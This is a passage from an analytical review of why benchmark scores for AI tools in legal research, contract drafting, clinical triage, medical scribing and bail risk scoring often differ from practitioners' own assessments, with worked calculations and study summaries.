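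The report's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover the products most US lawyers use for research. The participants were Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large provider, vLex, withdrew before publication, saying that the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, which tends to raise the average score of those that remain. At least one of the participants is also a Vals AI customer. The results are still good evidence that some AI tools can answer research questions well.

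### How a good score can include a bad citation

The Vals AI and Stanford results look contradictory, but the same answer could do well in one test and fail the other. Under Vals AI's scoring rules, an answer can earn 3 out of 3 for accuracy, 2 out of 2 for presentation, and 1 out of 3 for sources because some of its citations don't support what it says. Its overall score would be

50 × 3/3 + 40 × 1/3 + 10 × 2/2 = 73.3%

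This is about one point below the lowest-scoring AI tool's average and four points above the lawyers'. Magesh and colleagues would class the same answer as a hallucination if the faulty citations supported its main points. Partial credit makes sense for comparing tools, since a mostly correct answer is better than a useless one. But a lawyer deciding whether to file an answer unchecked needs to know how often answers contain a bad citation, which an average score doesn't show.

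*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that benchmarks check whether the authority offered for each important claim supports it and applies in the right court and at the right date. Scores would then better reflect what a practising lawyer checks, but grading would be slower because someone would have to read the cases.

### Why lawyers use tools they don't trust

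Lawyers have taken up AI quickly. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of lawyers used it, ABA Journal reports. In a 2026 survey of US attorneys, 70% of those at law firms used it at least once a week, according to Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026).

Lawyers' worry about AI has grown along with their use of it. Hilborne's *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (2026) reports on a LexisNexis survey of 543 UK legal professionals, of whom 94% used AI for legal work and 34% used it daily. Yet 83% were concerned about inaccurate or invented information, up from 57% at the beginning of 2024. LexisNexis sells AI that draws on its own legal database, so it benefits from lawyers' distrust of general chatbots. Its *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026) gives a more positive impression, with 90% of respondents confident using AI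 and 39% naming inaccurate or invented output as their biggest concern. The two results are compatible, because people can feel confident using a tool without trusting everything it produces.

None of these surveys asked lawyers to judge particular answers, so they can't show whether lawyers' distrust matches the tools' error rates. Interviews give a better idea of what lawyers object to. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender says that the Westlaw and Lexis tools write reasonable-sounding text but often cite cases that don't support it. Magesh and colleagues found the same fault using a strict benchmark, so on this point the practitioner's account matches the test results, and both contradict the advertising.

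Distrust would be reasonable even if the tools were much more accurate. If 98% of an AI tool's citations are sound, then by the earlier formula a brief with 20 citations has a 33% chance of containing at least one bad one. The lawyer doesn't know which citation is bad, so they have to check all 20. Professional bodies increasingly demand this. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include one on verifying AI-assisted work, and California's bar has proposed that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. One public database lists more than 2,200 court cases involving AI hallucinations.

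A tool that needs this much checking can still save time. A lawyer might need three hours to research a question unaided, while an AI tool answers it in a minute with ten citations that each take six minutes to check. If one answer in five is bad and the lawyer has to start again unaided, the average time is 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 hours. The lawyer would then have good reason to use the tool every day without trusting it. If each citation took 15 minutes to check, the average would be 3.1 hours, so the tool would be slower than unaided research even though its accuracy was the same.

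### Drafting contracts

A contract has few citations to check, so lawyers have to judge a draft by whether it does what the client needs. LegalBenchmarks.ai, a research group led by the lawyer Anna Guo, compared AI tools with human lawyers on 30 contract-drafting tasks in a study published in September 2025. The study's reviewers considered 56.7% of the human lawyers' drafts reliable on average. The best human produced reliable drafts for 21 of the 30 tasks (70%) and the best AI tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 22 (73.3%), a negligible difference.

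The study rated usefulness separately from reliability, and a draft can have one without the other. In tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of their drafts, compared with 55% for general-purpose tools and none for the human lawyers. A warning doesn't make the contract's wording more reliable, but it can stop a client from signing something unwise. But a busy in-house lawyer who already knows the risk may find it a nuisance.

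Separate averages for reliability and usefulness can't show whether lawyers found the reliable drafts useful. If 20 of a tool's 30 drafts are reliable and 20 are useful, as few as ten might be both. The other ten useful drafts would be unreliable, and these are the most dangerous because a lawyer is likely to adopt them. A study of drafting should therefore report how many drafts fall into each combination, as well as the two averages.

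Thomson Reuters now runs its own benchmark, CoCoBench, which it presents as closer to real legal work. Alexander (2026), the company's vice-president for CoCounsel's reliability, writes in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's performance on 50 complex tasks. Attorney review is a sensible method, but the company chose the tasks and evaluated its own product, so the exercise can't replace a test like the Vals AI test that Thomson Reuters did not join.

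### Judges who override risk scores

After an arrest in the US, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The score comes with a recommendation, which the judge can override. Like clinicians' responses to sepsis alerts, these overrides are judgments about individual predictions, and some can be checked against court records.

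However, the records don't show whether a detained defendant whom the score rated as safe would have caused trouble if released. Researchers can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones, because judges try to detain the riskier people.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges to estimate how often detained defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if released. Courts assign cases to these judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some release more of them. Suppose one judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are rearrested. A second releases 80, of whom 18 do so, and a third releases 90, of whom 22 do so. Each additional ten releases add four cases of misconduct, so a judge who released all 100 could expect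 about 26. This estimate holds only if the trend continues among the people whom even lenient judges detain.

The researchers used such estimates to compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same proportion of defendants. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it, and most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

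A randomised study in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. Court staff gave the judge the score if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that seeing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to defendants' later behaviour.

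Random assignment also offers a neat way around the missing outcomes, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues set out in a later analysis of the same experiment, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025). Take two random groups of 1,000 defendants, with invented results:

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, no misconduct | 560 | 590 |
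| Released without cash bail, misconduct | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail required | 300 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many defendants in each group would have behaved well if released without bail, but because the groups are random, that number, *N*, should be about the same in both. The judge required bail unnecessarily from *N* − 560 people without the score and *N* − 590 with it, which is 30 fewer whatever *N* is. With the score, the judge also released ten fewer people who went on to misbehave, so the score prevented 40 errors per 1,000 defendants in this example.

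In the real experiment, the researchers found no clear improvement in the judge's accuracy. They also estimated how well the court would have done by following the score's recommendations automatically. They could only calculate a range of possible results, because the score sometimes recommended release for people from whom the judge had required bail. The recommendations generally did worse than the judge, largely because following them would have meant requiring cash bail from too many people who didn't need it.

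The two studies differ in their courts, the scores they tested and the questions they addressed. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as the judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin researchers tested recommendations that also depended on a fixed cut-off for requiring bail. A score can rank defendants better than most judges and still produce bad recommendations if its cut-off is too strict. In that case, a court should move the cut-off before it discards the score or requires judges to follow it.

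Both studies also evaluate decisions mainly by missed court dates and new arrests. A judge may knowingly release a higher-risk defendant because detention would mean losing a job or leaving children without a parent. By that measure, the release would count as a mistake if the defendant missed a hearing, even if the judge had estimated the risk correctly.

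## Why do practitioners and benchmarks disagree?

When practitioners think less of an AI tool than its test scores suggest, either the scores or the practitioners may be wrong. The answer key can be flawed, as it was for Epic's first sepsis model, and practitioners' ratings can be noisy or biased. But scores and ratings can also conflict when both are accurate, because the test differs from the job. These differences take eight main forms, and a better benchmark could fix only some of them.

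### Test questions that differ from real requests

A benchmark score is an average, so it depends on the mix of questions:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Each w is the share of questions of one type, and each a is the system's accuracy on that type. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 60% of questions about managing chronic disease and 90% of all others. If those questions make up 5.5% of the test, the chatbot scores 88%. In a clinic where they make up 39% of requests, it would be right 78% of the time.

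*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. Only 5.5% were about managing chronic disease, which is the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Preventive care accounted for 2.7% of questions and 23% of visits. About 0.6% of questions included text copied from a medical record, such as a discharge summary. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions, and only nine of those were in the conversational benchmarks that most resemble chatbot use.

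Visits to a doctor are an imperfect standard, because people may ask a chatbot things they would never book an appointment for. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide little evidence about how models perform on the neglected topics, not that models do worse on them.

A likely sign of this problem is that practitioners' complaints cluster on topics the test rarely covers. Developers can fix it by adding questions on those topics, or by giving more weight to the existing ones if there are enough of them. The six benchmarks contain only 39 questions about malaria, so a score of 80% on those would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

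### Tests that supply all the information

An exam question usually lists the patient's relevant symptoms and test results. In practice, a doctor has to find these out, so the question doesn't test that part of the job. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Hager and colleagues in which LLMs that did well on licensing exams performed up to 15% worse on cases from real hospital records.

Benchmarks can require the AI to look for the facts. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) gives models up to 20 turns to question a patient before diagnosing. Their accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower than when they received the complete record. The best model reached 42% accuracy, although its questions covered only 14% of the information that the benchmark tracks. Another model covered 37% and did slightly worse, so asking more questions isn't enough.

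Practitioners who run into this problem tend to say that a tool is good once they have told it everything it needs to know. Lawyers can have the same experience. In the Vals AI test, for example, several tools misread a securities question.

### Single answers to problems that need a conversation

Some work takes several turns even when all the facts are available. A tutor has to see how a pupil responds to one hint before choosing the next, so TutorBench's single-reply format put OpenAI's study mode at a disadvantage. Single-answer tests can also overrate a tool, because they don't show whether it repeats itself or gives up too soon. Rajkomar and colleagues found that 91.9% of the health questions they classified were single-turn.

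Complaints about pacing, such as those from the tutors who supervised LearnLM, suggest that a single-answer test has missed something. Adding conversations with a simulated user to benchmarks only partly solves this problem. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter notes in *AI for Healthcare* that LLMs in the study by Bean and colleagues did well with simulated users but poorly with real people, who forget and misunderstand things.

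### People who decide what to do with the answer

The participants in that study were members of the public, not practitioners. With an LLM, they identified the medical condition far less often than the models did alone, and they chose the right place to seek care 44% of the time, compared with 56% for the models alone. They did no better than people without an LLM.

Doctors also leave good advice unused. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US physicians wrote plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but often omitted appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included all its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because the strict automated grader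 gave no credit for unstated steps that a physician would consider obvious.

A change in decisions doesn't guarantee better care either. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after an LLM commented. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found that the workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients and were happy with the advice. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But physicians who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the detection of the conditions tested. The academics had only the notes to judge from, and a plan that looks sensible on paper may not suit the patient.

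### What a better benchmark cannot settle

Raman and colleagues argue that better benchmarks can close only part of the gap between testing and use. Every benchmark makes assumptions about how people will use the AI, and its designers seldom state them. **Task assumptions** concern the exchange with the AI, such as who writes the question and how many turns follow. Researchers can test these by comparing the benchmark with real conversations. **Outcome assumptions** concern what happens next, such as whether people follow the advice and whether the score reflects the result that matters. A benchmark can't test outcome assumptions because it contains only questions and answers.

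They used the study by Bean and colleagues to estimate how much each assumption matters. Accuracy in identifying the condition dropped from 95% to 83% when patients' own wording replaced the doctors', and to 64% when a conversation replaced the single message. The rest of the fall, to 34%, they attributed to outcome assumptions:

95 − 34 = 12 + 19 + 30 = 61 points

By this estimate, better benchmarks could account for about half of the gap. But the 30 points are what was left over, so they include anything the researchers didn't measure separately. The split between the 12 and 19 points also depends on which assumption they dropped first. And the estimate may not apply to other tasks, since the whole gap was only 12 points when participants chose where to seek care.

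Raman and colleagues want designers to publish a BenchmarkCard, a form that states a benchmark's assumptions. Anyone thinking of using the AI can then note which of them hold in their own setting. This is a shortened version of the card for Bean and colleagues' test:

| Question | Type of assumption | Benchmark | Does it hold when patients use the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Task | Three physicians, with four others reviewing | No, patients write their own questions |
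| Do the cases contain all the information needed? | Task | Yes | Partly, since patients may omit or misreport facts |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No, there is a conversation |
| Is the AI's answer the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, the patient decides |
| What does the test measure? | Outcome | How often the AI chooses correctly | No, the result depends on whether patients follow the advice |

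Someone who read this card would know not to expect 95% accuracy, but not what accuracy to expect. To find out, Raman and colleagues recommend testing the task assumptions on a small sample of real conversations, then running trials for the outcome assumptions that matter most. They answer the objection that this costs too much by pointing out that later evaluation is cheaper when the assumptions hold. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards improve decisions.

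Their claim that no benchmark can settle assumptions about outcomes is right for tests of an AI by itself. But Bean and colleagues gave participants prepared cases with known answers, which shows that researchers can include people in a test and measure how often they reach the right decision. Such a test is slower, needs new participants for each model, and can't show whether patients get better.

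### Does the gap close when a chatbot can ask questions?

Practitioners and benchmarks may sometimes disagree because of a flaw in the test rather than in the AI. If the test's format prevents a system from working as designed, a better format could resolve the disagreement without a trial. The best evidence on this comes from a dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health chatbot.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency after a single message, without asking questions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it chose too low a level, typically advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. All 64 responses came from four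 cases of two illnesses, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures.

OpenAI replied that people use the product in conversation. When it reran the test and allowed follow-up questions, the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparent failures, according to Kucharski. But a model that asks for context may still give the wrong advice afterward. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their cases were clearer than real messages, so the true error rate was probably at least as high. That argument doesn't account for a real patient's ability to answer questions.

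*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest support for OpenAI's side. The researchers gave general-purpose models an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care only four times when it had to choose a lettered answer, but all 25 times when it answered in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's emergency recommendations rose from zero to 25. An early version of the paper concluded that natural interaction "rescues" triage.

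They withdrew that general claim after testing six models on Ramaswamy and colleagues' own cases. On the four emergencies, free text did worse:

| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 21% |

Every free-text answer that failed advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the LLM judges scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to an emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. A doctor might consider this conditional advice reasonable, but none of the scale's four levels covers it.

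The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in real use. But no one has shown that letting it ask questions would solve the problem, because none of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' formats let the patient reply. In Bean and colleagues' study, moving from one message to a conversation reduced accuracy. The next step is to test the chatbot with scripted answers to its questions, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues also recommend.

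### Averages that hide serious errors

A high average can hide a few dangerous mistakes. The first version of Penda's AI Consult gave actively harmful advice in 115 of the 1,469 records that physicians reviewed. Yet its guidance matched local guidelines in all but 14 records (99%), according to Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. At least 101 records with harmful advice therefore counted towards the 99%. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

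A practitioner who rates a tool highly but describes one or two frightening cases may be pointing to rare but severe errors. Benchmarks can capture these by grading errors by severity. In NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, specialists rated the harm from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions. The AI systems risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly by leaving something out. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

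Very rare errors remain hard to find. If a system makes no severe errors in *n* cases, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A system that makes none in 100 cases could therefore still make one in about every 33 patients.

### The time spent checking

Most benchmarks record whether an answer is right, but not how long a person takes to find out. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows how checking limits the time an AI tool can save:

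speed-up ≤ H / (P + L + V)

Here H is the time the task takes without AI, P is the time spent writing the request, L is the time spent waiting and V is the time spent checking. If a one-hour task needs two minutes for the request, one for the wait and 17 for checking, AI can make the work at most three times faster, even if it never makes a mistake.

OpenAI said that AI models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times faster than experts. Once experts reviewed the work and redid what failed, the speed-up for GPT-5 was 1.12 to 1.39 times. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times.

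Better accuracy may also save less time than you would expect from the score. In Lijo's mathematical model, a sensible worker's checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% saves about 12 minutes of checking. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% saves another 12 if mistakes are serious enough to make checking worthwhile, although accuracy rises by less than one point instead of nine. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, which tended to check either nearly everything or very little, so people may behave differently.

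Reiter cites a 2022 study in which an AI medical scribe cut report-writing time by 9%, and a 2025 study in which the best scribe cut it by 9.5%, although language models had improved greatly in between. He suggests that doctors still have to check the notes carefully. For a doctor who spends 10% of the day on reports, a 9% saving is about 1% of the day.

Lawyers have to check their tools' citations too, and *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) notes that generative tools often reveal little about their sources, making their answers harder to verify. Developers can reduce this work by having tools cite sources and state how confident they are. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimates that a firm must review only 49% of such a tool's output, compared with all the output of a tool that gives no sign of its confidence. If users call a tool accurate but say it saves them no time, checking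 is a likely reason. A benchmark could measure checking time by timing people as they review the output.

### Leaked test questions

If a model was trained on the test questions, its score partly measures memory. OpenEvidence alleged this about general-purpose models when it disputed the NYU results. A practitioner might notice that a tool handles textbook cases perfectly but struggles when the details change. That could be a sign of memorization, but it could also mean the model is easily distracted by irrelevant details. All the models in NOHARM did worse when Wu and colleagues changed details that should not have affected the advice.

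Comparing a model's scores on published and private questions is a better check for memorisation. Wu and colleagues deliberately let two models memorise NOHARM's public cases, and both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems they were actually evaluating showed this gap. Private questions largely solve the problem, as long as AI companies don't keep the questions that testers send to their systems.

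### Versions that change after the test

A score applies to one version of a system, and developers may change the model, its instructions or its sources at any time. OpenAI told Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model behind ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their main test on 9–11 January 2026. On 27 January, they tested the chatbot on four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, and all 128 responses were correct. They concluded that it recognises classic emergencies but misses those still developing. However, they acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests.

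The product practitioners use can also differ from the version researchers test. Wu and colleagues typed some of their cases into clinical AI products by hand, and the scores were lower than those from a direct software connection wherever they could compare the two. The tests took place at different times, so updates may explain some of the difference.

A sudden run of complaints from several sites suggests that an update has changed the system. A test run before the update can't measure that change, however good its questions are, so someone has to repeat it.

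### How to find the cause

| Cause | Check that would reveal it | Could a better benchmark remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions differ from real requests | Classify a few hundred real requests and compare the mix with the test's | Yes |
| Test supplies all the information | Remove facts that users wouldn't have at the start, then retest | Yes |
| Test allows only one answer | Run the same cases as single messages and as conversations | Mostly, but simulated users are easier than real ones |
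| A person makes the decision | Compare the AI's advice, the person's decision and the outcome | Not by testing the AI alone |
| Average hides serious errors | Count severe errors separately | Partly, since very rare errors need very large tests |
| Score ignores checking | Time the whole task with and without the tool | Yes, if it times people as they check |
| Test questions have leaked | Compare scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty | Yes |
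| System has changed since the test | Rerun the same private cases after each update | No, someone has to keep repeating it |

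## How reliable are practitioners' own judgements?

A benchmark without these faults would still sometimes conflict with practitioners, because practitioners make mistakes too. Doctors often disagree about the same answer, and they may be wrong even when they agree. They can also misjudge how much a tool has helped them, and its bad advice can make them miss things they would otherwise have noticed.

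### How often physicians disagree with each other

To check HealthBench's automated grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion, such as containing no factual errors. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed disagreement across 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case was one answer paired with one criterion, and exactly two physicians judged 94% of cases.

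The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. That makes kappa about 0.36, near the top of the range for the physicians in Real-POCQi.

Differences in strictness explain very little of this. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the verdicts by source:

| Source of variation | Share |
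|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| The particular case, and everything else | 81.8% |

Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading habits lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A test designer therefore can't eliminate the disagreement by dropping a few such graders.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences in answer quality that both physicians noticed. The split rate gives a rough estimate of each share. The chance that two yes-or-no verdicts on a case differ is twice the variance within the case, so a split rate of 22.5% implies a within-case variance of about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Roughly 60 of the 81.8 percentage points are therefore disagreement about the same case, and about 20 are differences between answers that physicians agree on.

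Missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked which conversations lacked important context or used ambiguous wording, and which raised a question with no settled medical answer.

| Type of conversation | Cases on which physicians split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
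| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians may easily agree that the evidence on a question is uncertain and mark down an answer that sounds too confident. But when a fact about the patient is missing, each physician may assume something different. Test designers could supply the missing facts, but this would make the test less realistic. A compromise would be to keep the question incomplete and have the graders agree beforehand on what a good answer should ask.

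That would remove only a small part of the disagreement, because these categories explain 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. The medical specialty, the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion also explained little. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they graded, so this doesn't rule out specialty as a reason Real-POCQi and the NYU study got opposite results.

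Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual physicians grade inconsistently. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

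### The highest agreement a metric could reach

Developers often judge an automated metric by how closely it matches physicians' verdicts, and disagreement between physicians limits how high that figure can go. Suppose two physicians judge each case, and the metric's verdict is compared with one of theirs, picked at random. A perfect metric can match every unanimous case, but on a split case any verdict will match only half the time. Its highest possible agreement is

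77.5% + 22.5% / 2 = 88.75%

Even this is generous, because it treats every unanimous case as settled, when a third physician might have disagreed. The ceiling for agreement with a new physician depends on how the disagreement is spread, and there are two extremes:

- On every case, 87% of physicians would give one verdict and 13% the other. Two physicians would then split 22.5% of the time, and a metric that always gave the commoner verdict would agree with a new physician 87% of the time.
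- On 45% of cases, physicians' opinions divide evenly, and on the rest they are unanimous. Two physicians would again split 22.5% of the time, but the best possible metric would agree with a new physician only 77.5% of the time.

A metric with 78% agreement might therefore be as good as possible or have nine points left to gain, and two verdicts per case aren't enough to tell which. Collecting ten verdicts on each of a few hundred cases would reveal more than two on each of several thousand. A metric can also agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge, since it only has to predict the more common verdict.

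### Agreement is not accuracy

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench answers, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. This doesn't establish that either is right, as Kaul and Khurshid show in *Position*, another ICML paper, which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes. They looked at 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians had judged whether an answer was factually accurate:

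| | Both physicians said yes | Physicians split | Both physicians said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 said yes** | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| **GPT-4.1 said no** | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The table is fully consistent with either GPT-4.1 or the physicians being more accurate. All three gave the same verdict in 3,175 + 205 = 3,380 of the 5,105 cases. If they were right in those cases and GPT-4.1 was wrong in all the others, its accuracy would be 66.2% and the physicians' would be about 88%. If GPT-4.1 was right every time, the physicians' accuracy would be 78.5%.

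GPT-4.1 matches an individual physician's verdict 78.5% of the time, about as often as two physicians match each other (75.4%). After correcting for chance, the kappas are almost identical, at 0.24 and 0.26.

GPT-4.1 is surely right in some of the cases where it disagreed with a physician and wrong in others. Its accuracy could even be below 66.2%, because all three judges may share some mistakes. To measure its accuracy, someone would have to check the disputed answers and a sample of the unanimous ones against evidence that doesn't depend on the graders' opinions. Stanford's researchers did this when they checked the answer key on unemployment law against the statutes.

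Such a check is harder in medicine. Kaul and Khurshid want benchmarks to use the results of randomised trials wherever possible. But a trial gives an average effect for the patients who took part, and many questions have not been tested in a trial. For those questions, a panel of physicians may be the best available standard. A majority verdict usually contains fewer errors than one physician's, though a panel can't correct a mistake most members make.

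### Do AI scribes save as much time as doctors think?

Doctors' opinions of AI scribes are easier to check, because medical record software logs the time they spend on notes. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compares the two at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Of 252 physicians who answered a survey, 86.5% said the scribe had reduced their documentation time. In the logs for the wider group of 310 users, average documentation time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per hour of scheduled appointments, so the physicians as a group were right about the direction of the change.

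Individual physicians' answers were a poor guide to who had saved time. For each extra minute saved per scheduled hour, the odds of a more favourable answer rose by less than 3%, which could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.975 for each minute added, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.01). The study estimated that a physician who saved no time had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe reduced documentation time "significantly", compared with 43% for one who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

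This analysis left out the ten physicians who said the scribe slowed them down, because they were too few to model. Including them might have strengthened the relationship a little, but a hospital still couldn't use such a survey to decide which doctors have time for more patients. In the logs, physicians who had been slow at writing notes before using the scribe saved the most time.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a similar mismatch in a pilot at a single medical group. Most users reported saving hours each week outside the clinic, but the logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or just over an hour in a five-day week. The comparison is inexact because the survey covered all users and the logs covered only frequent ones.

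The UCSF study had no comparison group, so the scribe may not have caused all of the fall. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) used a comparison group in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*. They followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, including UCSF, of whom 1,809 received a scribe, and compared the change in the scribe users' time with the change among the other clinicians over the same months.

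| Change with a scribe, per eight hours of scheduled appointments | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time on documentation | −16.0 minutes | −18.3 to −13.7 |
| All time in the record system | −13.4 minutes | −17.7 to −9.1 |
| Time in the record system outside working hours | −3.1 minutes | −6.8 to +0.5 |

The saving on documentation comes to two minutes per scheduled hour, less than half the fall recorded in UCSF's logs. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more, about 27 minutes of documentation per eight hours. But clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have a scribe, and those who expected to benefit were probably more likely to choose one, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

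A randomised trial avoids that problem. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), the more recent of the two scribe studies that Reiter cites, randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. Physicians with the Nabla scribe spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, which could easily be chance. Yet relative to the control group, physicians with DAX rated their workload 40 points lower on a 400-point scale, and those with Nabla 32 points lower.

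### Can a tool help without saving time?

Defenders of these tools can reply that time logs don't measure the main benefit. A doctor who no longer has to remember a conversation while typing may find the day much less tiring, even if checking the draft takes as long as writing the note. The DAX result fits this explanation, as does the finding that Stanford clinicians felt less burdened by patient messages although they answered them no faster. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-site study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout that other studies have found.

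Some of those studies report large improvements. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. But that study had no control group, and the single-group pilot found no significant change in burnout. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the evidence on scribes as limited. Even in the randomised trial, physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement in their ratings could reflect hope or novelty.

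The reply is still a good one, because only doctors can report their own mental effort, and feeling less exhausted is a real benefit. But a hospital that wants to know about effort should ask about it directly, because answers about time seem to mix the two. If managers take "it saves me time" literally and add patients to the schedule, they could remove the benefit that doctors were describing.

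### Do clinicians prefer the safer answer?

Studies can also ask clinicians which of two answers they prefer, as in Real-POCQi. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preferences are a good guide to safety, using data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote them. The clinicians also score each answer from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy, and a negative score marks a clinically meaningful failure. The data include 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries.

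Clinicians gave GPT-OSS 120B, the most popular model, a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most popular, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

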